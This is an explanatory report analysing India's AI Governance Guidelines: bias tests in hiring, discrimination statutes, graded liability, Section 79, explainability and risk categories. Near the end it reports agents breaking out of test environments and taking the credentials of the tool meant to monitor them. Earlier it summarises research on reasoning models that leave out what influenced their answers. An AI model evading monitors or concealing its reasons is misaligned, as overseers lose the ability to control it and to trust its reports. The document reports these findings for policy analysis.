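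*FairI Tales* (2025) tests 14 language models on scenarios closer to decisions about people than wedding stories are, where the wrong mix of castes does little harm by itself. It covers 85 identity groups, including castes, religions, regions and tribes, and uses about 20,000 scenario templates. The models showed strong negative biases against marginalised groups. Asking them to justify their decisions did not solve the problem, so employers have reason to be cautious about relying on a model's stated reasons.

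*IndiCASA* (2025) examines bias in AI models about gender, disability, caste, religion and socioeconomic status. Its dataset has 2,575 sentences that express or contradict stereotypes. The researchers had models complete open-ended prompts, such as one about where a family of a given caste lived, and used software to measure how closely the answers resembled the stereotypes. This produced a score from 0 (no bias) to 100. Every model tested showed some bias, which was especially persistent for disability and generally lower for religion.

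These studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. Whether a model completes sentences with stereotypes also does not determine whether it would reject a Dalit applicant's CV. The studies mostly examine what models write about people, which reveals little about how well the models work in different languages. For example, a tool that transcribes job interviews could mistranscribe applicants with strong regional accents and mark them down without producing any stereotypes.

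A more direct test is to change only the name on a CV. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias that is not specific to India, includes a test in which a model scores an applicant for a project manager's job from 1 to 5. The applicant has five years' experience and has led a team of eight to deliver a product on time, but has no formal certificate. Either 3 or 4 would be reasonable, so a single score can't reveal bias. If the model keeps giving 3 to names from one community and 4 to names from another, it is biased. An Indian employer could run this test in an afternoon with Dalit, Brahmin, Muslim and Christian names.

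The employer should run the same test on its human recruiters. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI-assisted hiring, cites a 2007 experiment by Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell, who sent matched applications to private companies in India. Compared with applicants with high-caste Hindu names, the odds of a callback were about two-thirds as high for applicants with Dalit names and about one-third as high for those with Muslim names. A biased AI tool might therefore still be fairer than the recruiter it replaces. But a company that trains a tool on its past hiring decisions could easily reproduce the same prejudice and apply it to every applicant.

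### Why the committee wanted Indian test data

The drafting committee recommended access to "evaluation datasets", standard collections of examples for testing AI systems, because developers cannot judge fairness in India without representative Indian data. For example, a system could get an excellent score for racial fairness on COMPAS, an American dataset of criminal defendants, and still penalise surnames common among Dalits.

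The government has plenty of other kinds of data. AIKosh, its platform for sharing datasets and models, had 1,500 datasets in August 2025, and the explainer put the number at more than 9,500 by February 2026. Neither total separates datasets suitable for testing fairness, such as any that could reveal caste bias, from datasets on subjects like rainfall or road signs.

Researchers have built several Indian tests, including the collections behind *FairI Tales* and *IndiCASA*. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) adds another, which covers 6 major religions and 136 caste groups. It mixes stereotypes with neutral and messy real-world sentences, on the grounds that testing models only on extreme examples could give a misleading picture of how they behave in use.

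All of these are tests for language models. An employer who wants to calculate the figures in the hiring example needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and private companies rarely record caste. Guessing it from surnames is unreliable, because the same surname can belong to different castes in different regions and some people drop theirs to hide their caste. Asking applicants directly would produce better data, but many would reasonably worry about how the company might use the answer.

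An independent auditor could collect the answers separately and give the company only group totals. The committee did not discuss this approach, but it fits well with their interest in privacy-enhancing technology. Alternatively, companies can test with invented CVs, which require no personal data but show only how the tool treats names.

### The four statutes on discriminatory hiring

The annex to the guidelines matches "discrimination in hiring decisions using AI recruitment tools" with four statutes but does not specify which parts of them apply.

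| Statute | Whom it protects | Does it bind private employers? |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 | People with disabilities | Partly |
| Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 | Transgender people | Yes, including in recruitment |
| Code on Wages, 2019 | People facing discrimination because of their sex or gender | Yes, including in recruitment |
| Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989 | Dalits and members of listed tribes | Yes, but through criminal law |

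The disability act has the most useful definition of discrimination because it covers effect as well as purpose. A video interview tool that marks down applicants with speech impairments could count as discriminatory even if nobody intended it to be. But the act's specific ban on employment discrimination applies to government establishments. Private employers have to publish an equal opportunity policy, and it is less clear how far the act's general ban on discrimination applies to their hiring.

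The transgender act is clearer about private companies, since it forbids any establishment from discriminating in recruitment. But its enforcement is weak because refusing to hire someone is not one of the criminal offences it lists, so a rejected applicant would probably have to go to court for a remedy.

The Code on Wages forbids employers to discriminate by sex when they recruit for the same or similar work. Its main provisions came into force on 21 November 2025, sixteen days after the guidelines came out. Until then women had to rely on the Equal Remuneration Act of 1976, which the annex does not mention.

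The atrocities act is the oddest law to apply here, because Parliament passed it to punish violence and humiliation. Its offences do include obstructing a Dalit or tribal person from taking up a job open to others, so a recruiter who told a tool to reject Dalits might well be guilty. But a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a crime. If a tool gives Dalit applicants slightly lower scores because of patterns in old data, there may be nobody to prosecute.

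Religion is the largest gap in the four statutes, none of which protects a Muslim or Christian applicant as such. They also leave out age, language, region and the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes separate from the Scheduled Castes. The Constitution forbids the state from discriminating on grounds of religion, and in 2021 the Supreme Court accepted, in a case about women army officers, that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects. However, those guarantees generally do not bind private employers.

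If group A in the hiring example were men and group B women, a rejected woman could bring a claim under the Code on Wages, although the code sets no threshold for deciding whether selection rates of 52% and 38% amount to discrimination. American regulators adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a problem. Group B's rate is 73% of group A's, so the tool would fail that test. If group A were Hindu and group B Muslim, with the same selection rates, a Muslim applicant rejected by a private company would have no claim under any of the four statutes.

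## Accountability and liability

Under the fifth sutra, those who develop or deploy AI should "remain visible and accountable". What each is accountable for should depend on its function, the risk of harm and the "due diligence conditions imposed" on it. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* suggest holding them accountable through a mixture of policy, technical and market mechanisms.

A rejected loan applicant knows which bank turned her down, but usually not which company built its credit model. The committee's recommendations on visibility would do little to help her find out, because they are mainly meant to show regulators who does what in the AI value chain. The committee did not suggest a public register of developers.

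### Answerable, responsible or liable

Suppose a hospital's computer system loses a blood test result. The hospital is answerable if it has to explain what happened, responsible if it had a duty to keep the result safe, and liable if it has to pay compensation or face punishment. The three usually go together, but not always. A railways minister may have to answer to Parliament for a crash she did nothing to cause, and an insurer pays for a fire it had no duty to prevent.

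The glossary defines accountability as an obligation to account for one's actions, "accept responsibility, and disclose results transparently". This covers being answerable and, less clearly, being responsible. Neither the definition nor the sutra mentions liability, so a company could meet the definition by publishing a frank account of its mistake without paying anyone. The committee dealt with liability in its recommendations, where it proposed a graded system.

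### How graded liability would work

Under graded liability, a party's share of the blame would depend on its function, "the level of risk anticipated" and "the degree to which due diligence is undertaken". Due diligence means taking reasonable care, for example by testing a system before selling it. The committee obviously meant that more diligence should reduce a party's responsibility, although it wrote that responsibility should be "proportional" to all three factors, which literally means that more diligence would increase it.

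The phrase "risk anticipated" is a more serious problem. A developer that never looks for risks will anticipate few, so it could be better off than one that tested thoroughly and recorded what it found. It would be safer to ask what a competent developer would have anticipated, as courts generally do in negligence cases.

The committee did not say who would grade liability, which could fall to the courts, the consumer commissions or each sector regulator. JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary, wrongly says that the guidelines require organisations "to adopt a graded liability system", though companies could not sensibly grade their own liability.

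The guidelines also give no scale for measuring due diligence. The executive summary refers to "whether due diligence was observed", a yes-or-no question, while the chapter refers to a degree. The committee did not specify whether the injured person has to prove carelessness or the company has to prove care. It left these points to its action plan, which lists "clear liability regimes" among the short-term tasks.

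### A triage model that misses a heart attack

Suppose a private hospital uses an AI model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. A 52-year-old woman who is having a heart attack arrives with nausea and an aching jaw. The model gives her a low priority, and she waits four hours. The delay leaves her with permanent damage.

The developer had trained the model mostly on men with chest pain and never checked how often it missed heart attacks in women. The hospital did not test the model on its own patients and, to shorten queues, stopped asking nurses to recheck low-priority cases. The doctor on duty had sixty patients, saw the low rating and did not order a heart tracing.

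Suppose a court values the harm at 2 million rupees. It scores each party from 1 to 3 for function and foreseeable risk, and from 0 to 3 for carelessness, then divides that amount among them in proportion to their totals. These scores are invented, and another judge might choose different ones.

| Party | Function | Foreseeable risk | Carelessness | Pays if the court adds the scores | Pays if the court multiplies them |
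|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3 | 3 | 2 | 842,000 rupees | 1,125,000 rupees |
| Hospital | 2 | 2 | 3 | 737,000 rupees | 750,000 rupees |
| Doctor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 421,000 rupees | 125,000 rupees |

The doctor pays more than three times as much under addition, although the court judges her conduct the same way. If she had done everything right and scored 0 for carelessness, she would owe about 333,000 rupees under addition and nothing under multiplication.

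Multiplication seems fairer to her, and "proportional" arguably implies it. But if the developer and the hospital had been careful as well, nobody would owe the patient anything. The committee noted that AI systems can cause harm "despite reasonable precautions", but did not say who should pay when they do. One answer is to make the developer or the hospital pay regardless of fault. Either could insure against such claims and spread the cost over thousands of patients, which the injured woman cannot do. But the premiums might lead a small hospital to give up a useful tool.

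The burden of proof may matter even more than the scale. To show that the developer was careless, the patient needs training data and test results that only the developer has. The doctor is much easier to blame because her name is on the chart, though she had the least influence over the model. The People First sutra could make this worse, because an error looks more like the doctor's fault when the hospital insists that its doctors have final control.

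Under a fairer rule, the patient would have to show only that the model gave her a low priority during a heart attack, and the developer and the hospital would then have to show what testing they had done. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, has a similar rule. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

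Under existing Indian law, the woman could bring a claim against the hospital for deficient service under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. The act also makes manufacturers liable for defective products, but it defines a product as something gaseous, liquid or solid, which fits software poorly. The Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines on AI call for a clear division of responsibility between developers and healthcare providers. The hospital and the developer could settle that division in their contract, but a developer with more bargaining power could pass most of the cost to the hospital.

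### Section 79 and content that AI generates

Online services regularly argue that somebody else wrote the content they carry, and Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 often protects them when they do. The triage developer could hardly make that argument about its own model's output.

The section applies to intermediaries, which the act defines broadly as those who receive, store or transmit electronic records for other people. Telecoms companies, search engines and cyber cafes all qualify. An intermediary is generally not liable for users' content if it does not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it. To keep this protection, it must also follow the government's due diligence rules and remove unlawful material after a court order or official notice.

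Suppose someone posts on a forum that a named surgeon sells kidneys. The surgeon can sue the person who wrote the post, but Section 79 would normally protect the forum. If a chatbot makes up the same accusation in answer to an innocent question, there is no other author to sue. The committee thought the immunity probably would not cover "many types of AI systems that generate or modify content". It wanted Parliament to amend the act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them.

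A company without immunity is not automatically liable. The surgeon would still have to prove defamation.

Parliament has not amended Section 79 since the guidelines came out, but a court has considered how it applies to ChatGPT. IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT left it out of search results while linking to its rivals. Sourav reports in *ChatGPT Is 'Originator', Not 'Intermediary' Under IT Act* that on 20 May 2026 Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur of the Calcutta High Court refused to order any change while the case continued. He found that IndiaMart had not shown a legal right to appear on a private AI platform.

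Kapur also took the provisional view that ChatGPT is an "originator", the act's term for whoever sends or generates a message, though IndiaMart would have lost at this stage either way. According to BananaIP, an intellectual property firm, he reasoned that search engines rank and display existing pages, whereas ChatGPT at least partly creates new records. The headline of JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026) makes this sound more final than it was. Kapur called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for trial, with expert evidence, according to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act?*.

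His reasoning supports the committee's doubt but raises another problem. Bar and Bench's *Generative AI* points out that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it. The act's definition of an originator includes someone who causes another to generate a message, so the user might qualify. Treating the user as the originator seems right if they dictate a libel and ask the chatbot to improve the grammar, but wrong if they only ask whether a surgeon is any good. Graded liability would suit this problem because it could account for how much of the harmful content the user supplied.

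### What the government has done about Section 79

The government has been less clear than the court. On 2 January 2026, MeitY sent X a notice after non-consensual explicit images attributed to X's own chatbot, Grok, flooded the platform. The ministry warned that X would lose its Section 79 immunity if it did not comply, according to the Supreme Court Observer. If the committee is right, X probably had no immunity for what Grok generated. The threat was still serious because X also relies on Section 79 for everything its users post.

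According to one legal analysis on Mondaq, a platform that only hosts another company's AI tool may remain an intermediary, while one that builds its own AI into the service has a weaker claim to that status.

The February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules left Section 79 unchanged but added to the due diligence it requires, including the labelling of synthetic content. It also resolved the concern that a platform might lose its immunity by removing posts, because removal could be seen as interfering with users' content. Under the new Rule 2(1B), a platform keeps its immunity when it removes content in line with the rules, whether a person or an automated classifier made the decision, as an article in LiveLaw explained. This protects platforms that take down a deepfake, but does not settle the legal position of the company whose model made it.

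In July, a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether the government would issue guidelines separating systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada replied that it "depends upon the nature of the service provided", the functions performed and the applicable law, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), an ANI news agency report. He did not promise guidelines, and a startup could not tell from his answer whether it had immunity.

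In November officials were considering a much bigger change. According to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), platforms that use algorithms to rank or promote posts could lose their general immunity, and only services that pass messages between users without interfering would keep it. One official argued that a platform which ranks posts is "no longer just a pipeline". That argument applies even more strongly to a chatbot that writes the content itself. The talks were at an early stage, and the change would need an amendment to the act. According to the digital rights group SFLC.in (2026), the talks also covered closer regulatory oversight of social media.

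MeitY has also proposed making platforms' immunity conditional on following the ministry's advisories, according to another analysis on Mondaq. Officials could then add duties for AI services more quickly, without going back to Parliament.

### Accountability without penalties

The committee did not want to rely on liability alone. Voluntary measures have no legal force, so it proposed other ways to put pressure on companies, including transparency reports, internal policies and techno-legal measures. Three more depend on someone checking what a company has done:

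- In self-certification, companies "validate their results through auditors or standards bodies".
- In peer monitoring, competitors and civil society groups watch for violations and report them.
- In committee hearings, regulators and parliamentary bodies question companies about their voluntary efforts.

Self-certification, as the committee describes it, sounds more like an audit, since an outsider does the checking. An annex blurs the distinction further by listing self-assessment as a type of audit. For a hospital choosing a triage model, a certificate the developer wrote for itself offers little assurance, and even an outside auditor may be lenient with a developer that pays its fees and can replace it next year.

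Peer monitoring works only if peers have information about the systems they monitor. Amnesty International had the motive and skill to audit Telangana's welfare algorithm but could not finish without access to the software. Competitors also have a motive, but they usually know just as little about how their rivals test products, and regulators may reasonably distrust their reports.

Hearings could be more effective because a company has to answer questions in front of people who can change the law. They suit famous companies best. The maker of a popular chatbot could lose some customers after a public scolding, but the triage developer sells to a few dozen hospitals and most patients have never heard of it.

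There is some evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises, though not from India. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on their promise to protect their models from theft. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so some may have had good security that they did not disclose. Peer pressure has the same limitation, because outsiders cannot reward or criticise practices that companies keep private.

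The committee also suggested rewards, such as official certificates, technical help and access to sandboxes, for companies that adopt voluntary measures. These might persuade a company to sign up, but they would do less to make it keep its commitments unless the rewards could be withdrawn, which the committee did not discuss.

### Complaints channels

The committee wanted organisations that deploy AI to make it easy for people to report harm "without fear of retaliation or undue burden", and to analyse the complaints and use them to improve their products. These channels would be separate from the proposed national database of AI incidents, so a complaint to a company would not automatically reach the government.

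In the triage case, the woman would first need to know that a model had set her priority. No sutra clearly requires the hospital to tell her. If she complained, the hospital could apologise and bring back the nurses' checks, but only the developer could retrain the model. Her complaint would need to reach the developer, and then every other hospital using the same model. The committee's feedback loop runs between an organisation and its own users, so it would not take her complaint that far.

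Graded liability could also discourage companies from running a good complaint channel. A hospital that has received ten complaints about missed heart attacks cannot easily claim that it did not anticipate another one, so its lawyers might prefer a complaint form that is hard to find. A regulator could counter this by treating the lack of a working channel as carelessness in itself.

India already has binding rules on complaints to online platforms, but officials seem unsure how well they work. One official told Business Standard that victims of deepfakes and intimate images mostly have to go to the police or a court, and that the government would probably propose letting them go directly to platforms. But the IT Rules already require platforms to act within two hours when the person affected complains about sexual content or impersonation. The official may have overlooked this rule, or platforms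 may not be following it.

### Should regulators forgive a first mistake?

In finance, the RBI committee recommended a "tolerant" stance towards "first time/one-off aberrations". The summary of its report also favours a more tolerant approach to compliance for low-risk AI, partly to bring more people into the financial system.

The drafting committee was less enthusiastic, although four people sat on both committees. It accepted that sector regulators could choose their own enforcement strategies, but emphasised that "rule of law is paramount" and that enforcement should prevent harm "while allowing space for responsible innovation".

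A regulator can waive the fine for a first mistake without violating the rule of law, provided it publishes the policy in advance and applies it to everyone, rather than quietly letting off a favoured bank.

There is a good argument for some leniency. Even thorough testing will miss some faults, and a bank that expects a fine for every error has a reason to hide its errors, so the regulator learns less about what goes wrong.

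AI errors usually repeat. A clerk may misread one application, but a faulty credit model will repeat the error on every similar application until someone fixes it. If the model wrongly rejects 3,000 people over a weekend, the bank could count this as its first mistake, while customers could count 3,000 separate ones. Similarly, forty hospitals using the same triage model could each report the same fault as their first.

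A regulator would do better to count faults than incidents, and to end the leniency once the developer knows about the fault. It could also make leniency depend on the developer promptly warning its other customers. As with sandboxes, waiving the fine need not affect the patient's right to compensation.

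## Understandable by Design

The sixth sutra calls for "clear explanations and disclosures" that help users and regulators understand an AI system. According to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, they should understand three things:

- how the system works
- what it means for the user
- "the likely outcomes intended by the entities deploying them"

The last item is easy to overlook. Suppose a lender's app recommends loans. It might accurately show a customer that it used her income and repayment history, but not that the lender set it to favour the most profitable loan. The lender knows its own intentions, so it can disclose them without special technology. The committee's wording is muddled, though, because likely and intended outcomes are different. A lender may intend only to reduce defaults, but a likely side effect is that street vendors with irregular incomes get fewer loans.

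The guidelines also leave unclear who counts as a user. The executive summary refers to "the intended user", which for a credit model could mean the loan officer. The glossary does not define the term. On that narrow reading, a bank could train its staff to understand the model and tell applicants nothing.

### Transparency, explainability and understandability

The glossary has separate definitions for three words that people often use interchangeably:

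| Term | Glossary definition, in part |
|---|---|
| Transparency | "Making information about an AI system available to relevant stakeholders" |
| Explainability | The ability "to express important factors influencing the AI system results" |
| Understandability | "Ease with which users comprehend AI operations and outputs" |

A system can have one of these without the others. A language model is highly transparent if the company publishes its code and all its internal numbers, but nobody can easily work out which factors led to a particular answer. A credit model that outputs "util_ratio_90d: −0.42" is explainable to the data scientist who built it but baffling to the applicant. Most people understand what a spam filter does, though the email company may have published nothing about it.

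The full definitions overlap more than this. Transparency also requires the information to be "understandable", and explainability requires a form that "humans can understand", without specifying which humans. The RBI committee's glossary, citing an international standard, calls for "comprehensive" information in its definition of transparency. The drafting committee weakened that definition by dropping the word and adding "to the extent technically feasible".

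### Explaining a scoring model

Suppose a tailor applies to a bank for a 200,000-rupee loan. The bank's model starts each applicant at 500 points, adds or subtracts points for four factors, and approves those who score at least 580.

| Factor | Rule | The tailor | Her points | Average approved applicant's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | +1 per 200 rupees | 18,000 rupees | +90 | +125 | −35 |
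| Years in business | +10 per year | 3 | +30 | +60 | −30 |
| Missed payments in the past year | −40 each | 2 | −80 | 0 | −80 |
| Monthly debt repayments | −1 per 100 rupees | 3,000 rupees | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| Total, including the first 500 | | | 510 | 665 | −155 |

The bank can explain this score completely. The missed payments account for just over half of the gap between the tailor and the average approved applicant.

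Many lenders use more complicated models, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. Two common tools, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each factor contributed to a score. SHAP adds the factors in different orders and averages how much each one changes the score. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. For a model as simple as the tailor's, SHAP would reproduce the last column of the table.

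If income and years in business tend to rise together, a tool may divide their effect on the score somewhat arbitrarily. The estimates also depend on which applicants the tailor is compared with. Next to other rejected applicants, who may have missed payments too, her low income might look more important. And neither tool checks whether the data is right. If the missed payments belong to another woman with the same name, SHAP will still show that they lowered the tailor's score.

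### Explaining a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is much harder to explain. It has billions of internal numbers, and usually no single one stands for income or missed payments. A bank can disclose which model it uses and what instructions and documents it gave the model. It can also change one detail of an application and see whether the answer changes. But it cannot read the reasons for a decision directly from the model, as it can from the tailor's score.

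Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

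Another experiment found a different problem at much lower rates. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself in this way in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned first. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be consistent and still fail to mention what influenced it.

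All of these models are now old, and neither experiment involved loans. Still, a bank should not let a language model reject the tailor and then write her a letter explaining why, because the letter could be fluent and polite but give the wrong reasons. A safer design would use the language model only to extract figures from her documents, let a scoring model decide, and take the reasons from how the score was calculated.

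### What is "technically feasible"?

The sutra requires explanations only "to the extent technically feasible". That phrase could mean whatever is feasible for the model a company has already chosen. A bank that picked an opaque model would then have to explain less to its customers than one that picked a simple model, which would reward the wrong choice.

Alternatively, a company could be expected to consider explanations when it chooses the model. This reading fits the sutra's name better, and the committee wrote that understandability should be "a core design feature, not an afterthought". On this reading, if a simple model would do the job nearly as well, a clear explanation is feasible and the bank has chosen not to provide one.

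The main argument against this reading is that opaque models can be more accurate. A lender using an opaque model might detect that a tailor with little credit history pays her suppliers on time, and approve a loan it would refuse using a simple model. She would probably rather have the loan than a clear explanation for being refused. But Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for structured data such as credit records, simple models often perform about as well as opaque ones. The argument for opaque models is stronger for X-rays or speech, where simple models do badly.

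The RBI committee reported that Indian financial companies often preferred simpler models, partly because these were easier to control and explain. Of the 127 institutions in one survey that were using or developing AI, only 15% used explanation tools like SHAP or LIME. This is not too alarming, since simple models may not need such tools. It is more worrying that only 18% kept audit logs, because a bank with no record of which data and model version it used in March may be unable to explain a March decision in June, however simple the model.

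The qualifier covers only technical obstacles, so it does not excuse a company that withholds an explanation because it is expensive, embarrassing or a trade secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a fraud detector works would help fraudsters, but the sutra contains no exception for it.

### Three ways to explain a refused loan

The bank could write to the tailor in at least three ways:

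1. **A general notice:** "We used an automated system to assess your application. It considers your income, debts and repayment history. We cannot offer you a loan."
2. **The main factors:** "We refused your application mainly because you missed two loan payments in the past year. Your income and your short time in business also lowered your score."
3. **What would have changed the result:** "You scored 510 and needed 580. Without the two missed payments, you would have scored 590 and we would have approved the loan."

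She learns almost nothing useful from the general notice, except that a machine was involved. The main factors would let her notice a mistake, such as a payment recorded as missed that she had made. The last explanation also gives her a plan, which is to pay on time for a year so that the missed payments drop out of the calculation. The bank would need to warn her that this is not a promise, because it might change the model or the pass mark in the meantime.

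| Explanation | Sixth sutra (not binding) | RBI's lending rules | Data protection act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | Probably expected | Not clearly required | Partly: which data the bank wants and why, but not that AI will assess it |
| Main factors | Probably expected, if an applicant counts as a user | Required, in writing | Not required |
| What would have changed the result | Not clearly expected | Not required | Not required |

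The strongest duty to give reasons therefore comes from ordinary lending rules, which apply whether or not the bank used AI. Lenders must give written reasons for rejecting a loan of any size within one month, according to ONDC's *Compliances Applicable in Relation to Lending*, a summary from a government-backed e-commerce network. Axis Bank, a large private bank, makes the same commitment to its customers. The Reserve Bank of India asks for the "main reason / reasons" in its rules for state-backed development lenders. On 28 November 2025, it also combined its conduct rules for commercial banks into one set of binding directions, according to TaxGuru's *RBI (Commercial Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Directions, 2025*.

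The weakness of the duty is that a bank might give "low internal score" as a reason. A score only summarises the reasons, and the tailor cannot correct or improve it without knowing what went into it. A regulator could cite the sixth sutra when deciding how specific a reason has to be.

In an annex, the drafting committee overstated the lending rules, writing that the RBI's digital lending guidelines "are now expected to incorporate disclosure obligations for AI-driven credit scoring". The RBI committee had only suggested this, along with a process for customers to contest AI decisions. The digital lending guidelines already required lenders to assess borrowers in a way that someone can audit, which helps a supervisor check the bank's model but doesn't give the tailor an explanation.

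The data protection act mostly covers the information that goes into a decision. Once its main duties start in May 2027, the tailor will be able to ask for a summary of the personal data the bank holds about her and have errors corrected. The bank will also have to ensure that the data it uses to make decisions about her is accurate and complete. But the act does not give her a right to know why a model rejected her.

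### Transparency reports

An explanation of one decision would not show the tailor, or a regulator, how often the model makes mistakes. To provide this wider information, the committee mainly proposed transparency reports. Part 4 of the guidelines advises companies to publish reports on how their systems could harm people and society in India specifically. Elsewhere, the committee suggested that the reports include the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), impact assessments or steps to reduce risk. It considered reporting a basic enough measure to apply to low-risk products too.

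A report written for a global audience would probably not be enough. For example, a useful report on a voice assistant for farmers would give its error rate in Bhojpuri and Tamil and describe what happens when the connection is poor.

Companies are advised to share a report confidentially with the relevant regulators if it contains "any sensitive or proprietary information". Some confidentiality is justified because a detailed account of how testers broke into a system would help attackers do the same. But nearly every useful report contains something proprietary, so this advice, read literally, would let a company withhold a whole report from the public because of one paragraph. It would be better to publish the report without that paragraph and give regulators the full version. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may also have no obvious regulator to send it to.

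It is unclear whether any company in India has published a report of this kind. The committee provided no template and no central place to file reports, so they would be hard to count. The period it suggested for MeitY's compliance schedule, which would have covered such reports, ended in November 2026. The closest equivalents are Microsoft's annual report on responsible AI, which covers the company's work worldwide, and the monthly reports that the IT Rules require from the largest social media platforms in India, which cover complaints and removed content, not the risks of AI.

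In finance, the RBI committee was more specific. It wanted banks and other regulated companies to say in their annual reports and on their websites where they use AI, how they protect customers and what complaints they have handled. It also wanted regulators to set a common format so that readers could compare banks.

### Language and literacy

The tailor may not be able to read the bank's letter. India's 2011 census counted 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each, and found that about a quarter of people aged seven and over could not read and write. A letter in English listing the main factors would be transparent and explainable, but most people who receive it would not understand it.

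The sutra does not mention language. The committee recommended that complaints channels be available in several languages and formats, but did not recommend the same for explanations. Existing rules are somewhat more helpful. Draft directions from the Reserve Bank of India for non-bank lenders require all communications to be in the vernacular or another language the borrower understands. The data protection act will require organisations to offer privacy notices in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution, which do not include Bhojpuri, a language with some 50 million speakers.

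The duty to give written reasons is of little use to someone who cannot read, even if the reasons are translated, unless she can also hear them. The RBI committee saw voice banking in regional languages as a way to reach such customers. It also suggested small models built for one language, task and field, such as a model that answers questions in Marathi about credit for small businesses. A model like this could explain the refusal over the phone and answer the tailor's questions. To avoid inventing reasons, it should work only from the factors the bank recorded when it made the decision.

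A stranger who calls about a loan and asks for account details may be a fraudster. The RBI committee therefore wanted AI voice calls to come from a verified series of phone numbers, and customers to be able to switch to a human at any time.

A bank can also measure how understandable its explanations are. Doctors sometimes ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, and a bank could similarly ask a sample of rejected applicants to explain why they were refused. If only 30 out of 100 could name the main reason, the explanation would have failed the other 70, even if it was entirely accurate.

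## Safety, resilience and sustainability

The last sutra combines three aims. Safety means not harming people, resilience means continuing to work through an attack or a breakdown, and sustainability means using few resources. The glossary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* does not define these terms.

Suppose an electricity company uses AI to decide which neighbourhoods to switch off when power runs short. The system is safe if it never cuts off a hospital. It is resilient if it keeps working when a server fails or an attacker feeds it false meter readings. It is sustainable if running it takes little electricity and water.

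Safety, resilience and sustainability can conflict. A backup server makes the system more resilient but uses more electricity. If the meter readings look wrong, the safest response may be to stop the system and call an engineer, but a resilient system is supposed to keep running. The committee did not rank the three aims.

Under this sutra, AI systems should have safeguards that minimise the risk of harm and be able to "detect anomalies and provide early warnings". An anomaly detector compares what a system is doing with what it normally does. If the electricity company's system usually switches off twenty neighbourhoods in an evening and then picks two hundred, the detector should send an alert. The sutra does not specify whether the alert should go to the company, a regulator or the hospital.

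A detector is also useless if the system it monitors can tamper with it. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, describe a series of incidents in which a leading AI company's agents broke out of their test environments. In one, the agents obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them. Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines, which do not say that monitoring tools should be out of reach of the systems they monitor.

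### Six categories of risk

The committee sorted AI risks into six categories. The last column below is a rough judgement about each category and does not come from the guidelines.

| Category | Examples in the guidelines | Would records of past harm reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | Deepfakes, poisoned training data | Often, because victims complain |
| Bias and discrimination | Inaccurate data that costs someone a job | Seldom, because applicants rarely find out |
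| Transparency failures | Training on personal data without consent | Seldom, because people rarely know a company used their data |
| Systemic risks | Disruption from market concentration or geopolitical instability | Mostly after a crisis |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | Mostly after a serious failure |
| National security | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons | Partly, because much of the evidence is secret |

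The categories overlap. A deepfake that a foreign government spreads before an election is both a malicious use and a threat to national security. The categories leave out environmental damage, although part of the seventh sutra is about it. Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* argues for adding it, along with the loss of jobs and of democratic oversight.

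The committee recommended a risk classification designed for India, because regulators cannot tell from a list of categories which systems to worry about most. The classification would take account of social, economic and cultural conditions and of vulnerable groups. The committee was particularly concerned about children, whom recommendation algorithms can keep hooked in ways that harm their well-being, and women, who are the main targets of sexual deepfakes.

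The committee had good reason to want this classification to rest on "empirical evidence of harm". A classification copied from Europe might leave out caste, and one based on speculation could burden Indian startups with rules against problems that do not exist. But the requirement is hard to apply to rare disasters.

### Harm that has not happened yet

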